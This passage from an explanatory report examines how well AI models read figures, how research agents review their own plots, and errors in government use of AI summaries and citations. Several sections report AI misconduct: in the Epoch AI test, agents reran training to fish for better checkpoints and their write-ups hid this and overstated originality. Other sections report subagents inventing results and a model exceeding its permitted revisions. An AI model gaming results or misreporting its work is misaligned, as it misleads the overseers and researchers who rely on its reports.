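| Carstensen | 300 bar, line and box charts and histograms | Within 5% | F1 of 79.1% to 96.0% for nine models |
| Polak and Morgan | 50 two-axis plots | Average error as a share of the data's range | 2.7% horizontally, 2.6% vertically; about 91% of points found |
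| Roy and colleagues | 48 papers with relevant figures | Within 0.5, 1 or 2 units, depending on the value | F1 of 0.97 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.72 for GPT-5.1 |

None of these studies measured a human error rate on the same charts. Cardaras and colleagues had two human readings of every bar but averaged them without reporting how much they differed. The human results in the previous section are the best available comparison, though they come from other figures.

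Cardaras and colleagues' system found 292 of 369 bars and read 237 of those to within 5%, so it read only 64% of all the bars that accurately. Of the bars it found, it read fewer than half to within 1%. Many of the worst errors occurred because the text-recognition software confused 2 with 7. A vision-language model would probably avoid that mistake, but the study did not test one.

The score of 0.97 in Roy and colleagues' study may overstate how well Gemini 3 Flash reads figures. All the papers had relevant figures, but the system could also use text and tables, and the score does not separate the three sources.

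Tolerance also matters more for some models than for others. When Carstensen tightened the tolerance from 5% to 1% on a second set of 529 synthetic charts, mostly horizontal bar charts, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 89.2% to 82.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 70.2% to 40.4%. An earlier version of the study reported much higher scores for some models on this set, but for 427 of the charts its scoring program had compared the answers with the years labeling the bars instead of the bars' values. Carstensen has withdrawn those results and says that accuracy on biomedical figures has not yet been established.

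Data is harder to extract from crowded scatter plots. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites work in materials science in which advanced models identified the axes, legend and overall trend but left out points or invented them where markers overlapped. A reviewer who checked only the trend would miss these errors.

### Survival curves

The best evidence concerns survival curves, also called Kaplan–Meier curves. These start at 100% and drop each time a participant dies or has another event of interest. Small marks often show censoring, when researchers stopped following a participant who had not had the event. Software can reconstruct approximate records for individual participants from the curve and the printed numbers of people still at risk.

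The usual measure of accuracy is the average vertical gap between the true curve S and the reconstructed curve Ŝ, with time t scaled to run from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ |S(t) − Ŝ(t)| dt.

A value of 0.02 means that the curves are two percentage points apart on average.

The image itself limits accuracy. *StochIKM* (2026) explains that software can locate a drop only to within about one pixel column, and a height only to within about half the thickness of the drawn line. If 100% spans 500 pixels and the line is three pixels thick, half the thickness is 0.3 percentage points.

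Debonneuil (2026), in *A low-cost LLM method to extract lifespan curves from published articles*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 21 published images for which the animals' individual lifespans were available. The extracted curves differed from the lifespan data by an average of 1.6 percentage points on seven panels from mouse studies and 2.2 points on 14 images covering flies, worms, voles and mice.

Debonneuil also tried the method on 99 survival figures from older and newer papers, many of them scanned. These figures had no underlying data, so Claude compared the extracted curves with the figures and Debonneuil checked its verdicts. The method read 96 figures correctly. In two of the three failures it missed a curve, and in the third it kept a curve at 100% until the last death. Another eight figures were unusable because the software had cropped them badly. Counting these as failures would lower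 the success rate from 97% to 90%.

An automatic check flagged all of these failures, along with 26 figures the model had read correctly. None of the 70 unflagged figures had a problem, but with a sample that small, the true failure rate among unflagged figures could still be as high as about 4%. Each reading cost less than a third of a cent.

Li and colleagues gave a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, tools to inspect files and run code. They supplied figures from 64 simulated trials both as ordinary images and as vector PDFs, which store the coordinates of the lines. The average gap was 0.10 percentage points for images and almost zero for vector PDFs. Saving an image as a PDF did not help, because the file still contained only pixels.

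The errors in data extracted from images hardly changed the estimated treatment effects. The average error in the logarithm of the hazard ratio was 0.0027, enough to turn a ratio of 0.750 into 0.752. But the figures were clean, each with only two curves and a complete table of the numbers at risk. In 12 of the first 62 completed image sessions, the model exceeded the permitted number of revisions, which gave it extra chances to correct its errors.

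Only *KM-GPT* compares AI and human digitizing on the same published figures. The system, which uses GPT-5, had a median gap of 1.8 percentage points on 538 simulated plots and failed to process two others. Its developers then used it on plots from three breast cancer trials that other researchers had digitized by hand. The table shows the median time in months to disease progression or, in the last two rows, to death.

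| Treatment | Published | KM-GPT | By hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bevacizumab + paclitaxel | 11.0 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| Bevacizumab + capecitabine | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Fulvestrant 500 mg | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Fulvestrant 250 mg | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Fulvestrant + selumetinib | 22.9 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Fulvestrant + placebo | 19.4 | 19.5 | Not reached |

The AI system was closer in four cases and tied in two. In the last row, the hand-digitized curve never fell to 50%, so it gave no median. These results show that human readings are not a reliable standard for judging accuracy, but six curves chosen by the system's developers can't establish that AI is generally better.

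### Forest plots

A forest plot shows the results of a meta-analysis, with a point and a confidence interval for each study and a pooled estimate at the bottom. Extracting its data requires reading the intervals, often on a logarithmic axis. No published study seems to have tested how accurately models do this from an image.

*AutoForest* (2026) extracts numbers from full papers and draws a forest plot from them. It was evaluated on 32 plots from 18 reviews by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. This evaluation can show whether AI helps people make forest plots, but not whether an official can trust an AI's reading of one.

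### How one wrong error bar changes a pooled result

Inverse-variance weighting, the common method mentioned earlier, gives each study a weight of 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. The pooled effect is the sum of each effect times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights.

Suppose three studies of 25 subjects each find effects of 5, 1 and 0, all with a standard error of 2. Each study's weight is 1/2² = 0.25, so the pooled effect is the plain average, 2. Its standard error is 1/√0.75 = 1.15. The 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3, which includes zero, so the studies have not established that there is any effect.

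Now suppose a model measures the error bar in the first study correctly but takes it for a standard deviation. It divides 2 by √25 and gets a standard error of 0.4. The study's weight rises to 1/0.4² = 6.25, which is 25 times too high, and the pooled effect becomes

(6.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0)/(6.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 4.67.

The first study now has 93% of the total weight instead of a third. The 95% interval runs from 3.9 to 5.4, so the result looks large and certain.

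How much the mistake distorts the result depends on which studies it affects and on the statistical method. If the AI model made the same mistake in all three studies, the pooled effect would still be 2, but the interval would shrink to 1.5 to 2.5. Many reviewers use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies and so weights the studies more equally. With a common version of that method, the mistake in the first study raises the pooled effect only to 2.4, and the interval still includes zero.

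Reviewers in the osteoporosis review looked for this mistake by rechecking every extreme effect from a graph against the caption, the definition of the error bars and the sample size. They did not guess when the type of error bar was unclear. But in the example above, the effect of 5 is correct, so a check that looks only for extreme effects might miss the mistake.

### Which errors average out

Independent random errors shrink as a review averages more studies, but many other errors do not shrink this way. If each effect has a typical reading error of 5 units, the average of 25 equally weighted effects has a typical reading error of 5/√25 = 1 unit.

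| Error | What happens in the pooled result |
| --- | --- |
| Random small misreadings of the means | They shrink as the number of studies grows |
| Both groups in a figure read too high by the same amount | The error cancels when reviewers subtract one mean from the other |
| All values in a figure too high by the same percentage | The difference is too large by that percentage |
| Values pulled toward an expected pattern | The errors can add up across studies |
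| Standard error taken for a standard deviation | The study gets too much weight, by a factor equal to its sample size |

Polak and Morgan found that when points lay at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.1, 5 and 6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often reported the fifth as 4. They identify this tendency to continue a sequence as the main source of error. It affected horizontal positions more because those are more often evenly spaced. Using the same model on more plots would not remove this error.

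Even random errors in reading the length of error bars don't fully average out, because a study's weight depends on the square of its standard error. Reading the standard error 20% too short multiplies the weight by 1.56, and reading it 20% too long multiplies it by 0.69. These multipliers average 1.13 rather than 1.

Averaging across studies also does little to offset reading errors in a small review. Carstensen gives an example in which two groups have means of 20 and 22 and a standard deviation of 5. The standardized difference, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 0.40. If a model misreads both means by 5% in opposite directions, the result can be as low as −0.02 or as high as 0.82. Most of the chart benchmarks that use a 5% tolerance would count both readings as correct.

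### What review organizations require

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all set standards for evidence reviews, adopted a joint position on AI in 2025. Under that position, reviewers are responsible for the whole review, including anything AI contributed. They may use AI under human oversight if they can show that it does not compromise the review's methods, and they must report any use in which AI makes or suggests judgments.

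Reviewers could now cite several accuracy studies to justify using AI to read survival curves. They would have much less to cite for using a language model to read bar charts with error bars in medical papers, because Carstensen's charts were synthetic and Cardaras and colleagues tested a different kind of system. *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, a benchmark of language models for meta-analysis, concludes that the models can assist reviewers but are not reliable enough for full automation.

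*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined roughly 2,200 reviews from Cochrane, Campbell and Environmental Evidence and found only one that explicitly reported using machine learning for data extraction. Some reviewers may have used AI without reporting it.

Training slides from Cochrane describe a study in which AI replaces one of the two human extractors in real reviews. The study compares this pairing with two human extractors on agreement, accuracy and time. Agreement alone would be a poor measure for figures, since both extractions can give the same length for an error bar and be wrong about what it represents.

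## AI agents that read their own plots in automated research

An AI research agent, a model that writes and runs code and chooses its own next steps, usually still has the data behind the plots it draws. It can therefore get the numbers without reading the plot, whereas people who extract data from a published figure usually have no other source. Some research systems nevertheless show the plot to a vision-language model and choose the next step based on that model's verdict.

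*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a system that uses a vision model to review its own figures at two stages. While experiments are running, the model comments on each new figure. Once there is a draft paper, the model receives each figure with its caption and the passages that refer to it, checks that they agree, and looks for missing legends and duplicate figures. In the version described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), GPT-4o critiques the plots, and the system creates new experiments to address the problems GPT-4o raises.

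If an agent misreads a plot during its experiments, the error can change which experiments it runs, and the finished paper may contain no trace of the mistake. Readers could still notice a misreading made while drafting the paper, because the wrong sentence appears next to the correct figure.

### How one system checks a plot

The fullest description of such a loop comes from Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities*. They added plot review to cmbagent, a system of cooperating agents for scientific data analysis. In its correction mode, it works like this:

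1. Coding agents write and run a program that produces a plot.
2. GPT-4o writes a checklist of what a correct plot for this task should show.
3. A vision model compares the plot with the checklist, without seeing the code.
4. If every item passes, the work continues. Otherwise the model lists the problems.
5. A debugging agent uses the list and the code to propose fixes, the coding agents redraw the plot, and the vision model looks again. This repeats until the plot passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

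In one documented run, the task was to plot how strongly the radiation left over from the early universe varies at different angular scales. According to the checklist, the first peak should be near 220 on the horizontal axis (ℓ), at a height of about 5,600. In the plot, it was near 900 and orders of magnitude too high. The debugging agent traced both problems to a line of code that multiplied the values by ℓ(ℓ+1)/(2π), a factor the software had already applied. The factor is about 7,700 at ℓ = 220 and grows with ℓ, so applying it twice moved the peak to the right as well as up. The corrected plot passed the check.

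This run shows that plot review can catch a serious error, but catching this one did not require reading the plot precisely. A model that placed the peak at 800 or 1,000 would have reached the same conclusion.

The check also worked because theory had already established what the plot should look like. If the data had contained a real surprise, the same procedure would have sent a correct plot back for debugging, pushing results toward the expected answer even if the vision model read every plot perfectly. Gandhi and colleagues built a second mode, for discovery, in which unexpected features lead to new experiments instead of repairs, but someone has to choose the mode before the surprise appears.

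Repeated attempts also raise the chance that the vision model will accept a faulty plot. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a faulty plot 20% of the time and the debugging agent never finds the fault. If the verdicts are independent, the plot has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts (1 − 0.8³).

### Gains from showing the agent its plots

In discovery mode, the vision model notes unexpected features, another agent proposes three to five competing explanations, and the coding agents test them all. In one example, the system first fitted a single bell curve to a spectral line, which shows how the brightness of a gas varies with its velocity. Looking at the plot, the vision model noticed a dip in the middle and a W-shaped pattern in the errors, which prompted the system to compare five models. It chose the one that had generated the data, relying largely on a numerical score that penalizes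 unnecessary complexity.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the system on ten tasks of this kind. Coding agents with no feedback solved two or three. The full workflow solved five when the judging model received only summary statistics. With plots, the workflow solved seven when GPT-4o was the judge and eight when Gemini 2.5 Pro was.

Neither judge lost a task when it switched from statistics to plots, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because there were only ten tasks. Gemini gained three tasks and lost none, and a split at least that uneven would occur a quarter of the time if plots made no difference.

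The test also can't show how often the judge raises false alarms, because in all ten tasks the data came from a different model than the one the agent started with, and requesting more experiments was always the right decision. The text version received only the statistics that the coding agents had printed, not the full data, so the results favor plots over a short list of statistics but don't show that plots are better than a thorough numerical analysis.

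Gandhi and colleagues give no separate error rate for the vision model's readings. Every version of the system failed the same two tasks, and the results don't show whether a misread plot was the reason.

### Calibration plots from quantum computers

A better measure of such verdicts comes from quantum computing. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, drift over time, so technicians repeatedly run short experiments to retune them. Each experiment produces a plot, which someone has to read to decide whether the experiment succeeded and, if not, what to change. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can make that decision.

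The benchmark has 243 samples, 186 simulated and 57 from real hardware, covering 22 kinds of experiment. Six types of question test whether a model can describe the plot, classify the outcome, explain its significance, judge whether a fitted curve is reliable, extract parameters and diagnose the calibration. The diagnosis is a status such as "success" or "no signal", with a correction where one is needed. The models received the plot and a text explaining the experiment. In a second version of some questions, they also received example plots with the correct answers.

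| Model | Description | Diagnosis, no examples | Diagnosis, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5 | 71.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9 | 61.3 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.1 | 55.6 | 42.4 |

Scores are out of 100. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions, including their own, but a program graded the diagnoses.

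All five models described the plots well but were much worse at diagnosing them. Examples closed most of the gap for four of the models, which suggests that those four could detect the relevant features but not interpret them without help. The Qwen model did worse with examples, so an office can't assume that adding them will help its own model.

Some errors were more clearly visual. Judging whether a fitted curve follows the data takes little specialist knowledge, yet the share of unreliable fits that models called reliable ranged from 6% to 74%. An agent that accepts a bad fit will use the fitted parameters in its next step.

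In 85% of the wrong diagnoses, the model reported success when the experiment had failed. Some bias toward this error is inevitable, because only failed experiments can be wrongly reported as successes, and most of the benchmark's scenarios may be failures. But there are about four scenarios per kind of experiment. If one of the four is success, a model that chose a wrong status at random for a failed experiment would pick success only about a third of the time.

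This is some of the clearest evidence that models' readings of figures are biased toward the desired conclusion. Nobody in the test expressed a preference, so the evidence doesn't show that the models were trying to please anyone. Cao and colleagues attribute the bias to missing expertise. Some failed experiments look much like successful ones, and models that can't tell them apart tend to interpret both as successes.

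For an agent running a laboratory, a false report of success is more harmful than a false report of failure, because it lets the agent move on with a badly tuned qubit, whereas a false failure leads to a repeated measurement. Even at Gemini's score with examples, about ten diagnoses in 100 would be wrong. If 85% of those were still false successes, the agent would accept eight or nine failed calibrations. The number would be lower in a laboratory where fewer experiments fail. Cao and colleagues note that the results of one calibration step can invalidate others, but they tested every question in a separate conversation, so they did not measure how far an error spreads.

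NVIDIA, whose researchers led the study, also released a model trained for this task. It scores 75.3 on diagnosis without examples, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 42.4 when given examples.

### Two research tests where figures played little part

Two prominent tests in 2026 found serious faults in research by AI agents. Neither is evidence that agents misread figures.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI summarize a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

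Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention its own. Both write-ups also overstated the originality of their methods.

Owen and Bye trace the inflated results to these reruns, not to a misread plot, so better chart reading would not have helped. If a useless method's scores are normally distributed around the baseline, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. A model that read a plot of that best run perfectly would still report an improvement.

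Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers review the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and to the writing.

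The main problem with figures here was that they were missing. One agent's paper had no data plots in its main text, while the original paper had 15 visualizations. A repeat of the other project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a draft with badly formatted figures. These are failures of presentation, and the reviewers did not attribute any wrong conclusion to a misread plot.

The study found five cases in which a subagent, a helper that the main agent assigns work to, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five before the final draft.

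### When an agent needs to look

An agent can look up the number behind a bar in its own plot with almost no effort, and doing so avoids misreading axes, scales or error bars. The stronger reason to look at the plot is that it can reveal something the agent did not think to calculate. Cao and colleagues point out that fitting a standard curve assumes the curve is the right one, and that the fit can fail without warning if the curve is wrong. Gandhi and colleagues found that agents working from statistics often overlooked patterns in the errors that were visible in the plots.

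It therefore makes sense for an agent to look for problems in the plot and then check them against the data. If a vision model reports a dip, the agent can calculate how deep it is and whether noise could explain it.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which evaluates agents on 100 research tasks, reports that many errors, including wrong units and magnitudes, can be detected only by recalculating a number from the agent's own code and data. The evaluation's AI judge can therefore rerun calculations as well as read the agent's record of its work. A plot of wrongly scaled data accurately shows the wrong values, so a reader can notice the error only if they know roughly what values to expect.

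Sometimes the agent has no numbers to look up:

- **Other people's papers.** A rival method's results may appear only as a curve.
- **Instrument screens.** Older equipment may display a reading without exporting it.
- **Images.** In a microscope picture, the image itself is the data.

The figures that agents read in AI research probably come most often from published papers, because a new method has to beat earlier ones. Suppose a rival method scored 80, an agent misreads the published curve as 82, and the agent's own method scores 81. The agent will conclude that its idea failed, even though it has the raw data from its own experiments and measured its own result correctly.

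### How an early verdict affects later work

No one seems to have traced the effects of a misread figure through a whole automated research project, but logs studied by Kirgis and colleagues show what can happen after a different kind of early mistake. One agent had to design a method for detecting when a prediction model becomes unreliable on new data. Within 14 hours, it had considered six approaches and rejected them all based on weak experiments. It had about 110 hours left but never returned to a different approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not work, a conclusion one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

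The agents were better at correcting claims they were still working on. The same agent later got a result that seemed to reverse its main finding, checked the statistics and found an error. The agent on the other project ran a test that overturned its main claim. Later work gave both agents a reason to re-examine these claims, but an abandoned idea produces no new results that could reveal the mistake of abandoning it.

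A misread plot could do lasting damage by leading an agent to drop a good idea. Suppose a good idea has to pass four plot reviews, and each wrongly rejects it 10% of the time. It survives all four with a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the agent recalculates the result from the data before dropping an idea, and this catches nine out of ten wrong rejections, the probability rises to 96% (0.99⁴). In calibration, by contrast, a verdict of "success" most needs a second check.

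These cases are very weak evidence of how often agents misread their own plots. Gandhi and colleagues chose their two detailed examples to demonstrate the system. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours analyzing their logs, according to their own summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. But they had only five runs, including two pilots, and they were not looking specifically for misread figures. Even if none of the five runs contained a misread figure, the true share of runs that do could be as high as 45%.

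The rate at which an agent misreads its own plots would be fairly easy to measure, because the agent has the data behind every plot it draws. Researchers could save each verdict with its plot and data, work out the correct verdict from the data, and count the disagreements, including those on branches the agent abandoned.

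## Case reports from government and policy documents

Governments already use AI summaries in decisions about individual people, and some of the errors have become public. The cases in this section show how faulty AI output gets into official work. They concern text and references, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model misreads a figure.

Britain has a public register on which government bodies declare the automated systems they use. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have registered tools that summarize. The register doesn't show how often officials rely on a summary without opening the original. Campaigners and members of Parliament spent months asking about two tools that are missing from the register, so more is known about those.

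### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to condense asylum interview transcripts, which can be more than 50 pages long, for its officials who decide claims. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about policy on the applicant's country. Both run on GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group.

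The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots of the summary tool in 2024. Technical specialists read every summary before a decision maker saw it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information. Decision makers who used the rest got through transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups.

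The quality finding applies only to summaries that specialists had already screened, so it can't show what happens when a faulty summary reaches the person deciding a claim. The evaluation also doesn't give the number of decisions in the sample, and a small sample could miss a real effect. The surveys were also small. The evaluation reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six of the 26 people who answered the first survey. Only six people answered the second, and the Home Office left their answers out.

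In April 2026 the Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers. By the end of July its specialists had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The remaining 19 are unexplained. Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 summaries reviewed again failed.

The rule for failing a summary had also changed since the pilot. Illingworth quotes a freedom of information reply in which the Home Office said a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview.

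| | Pilot, 2024 | General use, April to July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203, or roughly 0.3% |
| Reasons to fail | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low consistency score |
| Failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% at second review |

The 15% is the 30 second-stage failures as a share of all 203 summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes Open Rights Group's conclusion that both rates are "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. They are higher, but the rules differ, so the comparison doesn't establish that the tool got worse. Under the newer rule, a specialist could fail an accurate summary for being unhelpful, but the rule is also more lenient about omissions, so summaries that the pilot's specialists would have removed may pass.

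The marking form has five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. Specialists score relevance, but a low score doesn't make a summary fail, though they could still fail one with a serious gap for not being useful. If an applicant describes three arrests and the summary accurately describes only two, it could pass because it agrees with the transcript and gives a fair idea of the case. A chart summary that gave two means correctly but left out their confidence intervals could pass the same test.

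If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate for all summaries was probably between 17% and 28%. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Open Rights Group and Illingworth base their estimate that 0.3% were checked on about 17,500 asylum cases a month, or 70,000 in four months. That total is probably somewhat too high, because a minister said on April 20, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that the tool was not yet in operational use. Counting only from that date gives about 59,000 cases, of which the specialists checked 0.34%. With one summary per case, a 17% failure rate would still mean about 10,000 failed summaries.

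Caseworkers reported few of these failures. The inbox for complaints about summaries received seven reports in four months, while the specialists found 45 failures in just 203 summaries. Some caseworkers may have noticed errors and not reported them. Others may not have noticed them, and the pilot's summaries made checking harder because they didn't show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

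### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

The Home Office's main safeguard is that a person decides every claim. In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the department kept caseworkers from receiving inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, replied in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) that the tool is an aid and that officials cannot use it to decide a claim. Ministers also say caseworkers still read every document. A monthly quality check covers whether they have done so, but not the summary itself.

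Illingworth sees a contradiction here, because the 23 minutes saved were minutes spent reviewing transcripts. In his view, the tool therefore saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This goes a little too far, since someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the same pages faster. If 23 minutes is a 32% saving, reviewing took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it, and users in the pilot said the summary helped them get oriented. But the pilot's results don't show whether users read faster or skipped pages. The difference matters because only a caseworker who reads the relevant page can notice that the summary left something out.

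Applicants may correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary, even though they would be the best people to spot an error in it. The Home Office also doesn't specifically tell them that it used AI.

The policy search tool is checked even less. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August that the Home Office had stopped testing it. In the pilot, 79% of the users surveyed were confident that its answers accurately represented the policy documents, but users' confidence is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with the documents.

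Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it has a reason to stress the failures. But the counts come from the Home Office, and the department did not defend the summaries as accurate in its main public reply. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions, and that the department monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations. The borders inspector, who had earlier found that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools "varied", has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections.

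The 22% is a failure rate for summaries. Nobody has published a count of asylum decisions that went wrong because of a faulty summary, and some caseworkers will have read the transcript and ignored the mistake. The rate also covers only text, written by a model from 2024.

### Deloitte's reports for Australia and Newfoundland

The Home Office at least wrote down a standard and checked some of its summaries against it. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes two reports that the consulting firm wrote for governments in 2025, in which outsiders found errors after publication.

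| | Australia | Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Welfare compliance | Health care staffing and services |
| Published | July 2025, 237 pages | May 2025, 526 pages |
| Cost | About 290,000 US dollars | Nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars |
| What was wrong | Nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment | Nonexistent papers, and real researchers named as authors of work they had not done |
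| Who found it | A researcher | The Independent, a local news outlet |
| Correction | A revised report that disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, and a partial refund | Deloitte said it was correcting a small number of citations |
| Recommendations | Unchanged, according to Deloitte | Unchanged, according to Deloitte |

In the revised Australian report, Deloitte wrote that the updates "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings, and recommendations". Deloitte Canada said it "firmly stands behind the recommendations" and that its corrections did not affect the findings. It also said AI had not written the report and had only been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations".

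The firm could be right, since a report may cite five studies for a point that still holds without the fifth. But the Independent found that the Canadian report had used invented papers to draw conclusions in cost-effectiveness analyses, where the result often depends on a number taken from a source.

In a hypothetical case, a province considers paying nurses a $10,000 bonus to stay. Suppose it could pay only nurses who would otherwise leave, and a cited study found that the bonus keeps one in five of them. Each nurse retained would then cost $50,000. If the true rate is one in 20, the cost is $200,000. If the study turns out not to exist, nobody knows which rate to use. Replacing the citation is enough only if a real study supports the same rate.

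A misread figure could cause the same error in the calculation. If the rate came from a chart in a real study and a model misread 5% as 20%, the cost per nurse would be wrong by the same factor of four. Checking the reference list would not reveal the error, because the citation would be correct.

The Canadian errors stayed in a public report for about six months. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, told the Independent that a paper listing her as an author "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of the six other listed authors. Neither government caught the false references before publishing its report, although checking whether a paper exists is one of the simplest tests a reviewer can do.

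### Invented evidence in refugee cases

Two court cases reported in 2026 involve decisions about individuals rather than policy advice. In Britain, the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, who said they had fled severe domestic abuse. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, the judge found that key evidence behind the refusal did not exist and suggested that AI might have invented it. The case is firm evidence that a government decision relied on a false source, but weaker evidence of an AI error, because the judge only suspected that AI was involved.

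Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that an adjudicator in Canada relied on a "phantom" citation in removing the refugee status of a man who had lived in the country since 2016. A Federal Court judge concluded that the error undermined the decision. A citation to a nonexistent case does not by itself prove that someone used AI.

The outcome differs from Deloitte's account of its own reports. Deloitte decided for itself that its recommendations still held without their sources, whereas the Canadian adjudicator's reasoning had to satisfy a judge. Policy reports rarely get this kind of review, so a ministry can act on a recommendation for years without anyone having to show which sources it depends on.

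Such errors are common enough that people keep lists of them. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by October. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. These lists show that the problem recurs, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate without a count of error-free documents.

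### Why misread figures are harder to discover

Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, even without expertise in the subject. If the paper is missing from the journal, its index and its supposed authors' publication lists, it almost certainly doesn't exist. To check a value taken from a figure, someone has to find the original document, work out which figure and panel the value came from, and read it again. If the two readings differ by a few percent, the checker also has to decide whether that is an error or ordinary imprecision.

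Many people have a reason to look up a reference. Researchers notice when they are credited with papers they never wrote, opposing lawyers look for weaknesses in a case, and journalists can check a public report from home. But almost no one is in a position to catch a misread value in a confidential briefing. Even in a published report, a reader who follows the citation will find a real paper on the right subject and may not go on to check the value.

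Finding one false reference also tends to expose others, because it gives people a reason to check the whole list. If a report has ten invented references and each independently has a 10% chance of being noticed, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A misread chart value is more likely to pass for a typing mistake, which gives nobody a reason to check the other charts.

The type of error affects whether people blame AI. A plausible but nonexistent paper attributed to real researchers is a well-known sign of a language model, and the judge in the Moroccan case suspected AI because the evidence didn't exist. Reading the wrong line on a chart or confusing thousands with millions is less likely to raise suspicion, because people make these mistakes too. An office that discovers a wrong value may just correct it, and the error will never appear on a list of AI incidents,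 even if a model made it.

The number of known cases is a poor guide to how common each kind of error is, because some kinds are more likely to be discovered and attributed to AI. For illustration, suppose official documents contain 1,000 invented references and 10,000 misread values, and people identify 20% of the references but only 0.1% of the misread values as AI errors. The public would know of 200 invented references and 10 misread values, although misread values were ten times as common. A short or even empty list of known misread values would therefore be weak evidence that such errors are rare.

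Errors that are hard to find could still be rare, and the Deloitte reports and court cases provide no estimate of N for figures. The Home Office's check is a better guide to getting one because it started from a set of outputs, not from complaints. An office could draw a random sample of the statements in its briefings that a model took from figures and have someone compare each with the original figure. It would need to record the model, the date and whether the model could run code on the image, and to count missing intervals and conditions as failures, which the Home Office's rule does not do.

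## Whether human checking and other verification catch the errors

The Home Office and the organizations that set standards for evidence reviews make people responsible for an AI model's mistakes. Experiments on people give some reason to doubt that the responsible person would notice a mistake.

### Memory is a poor check

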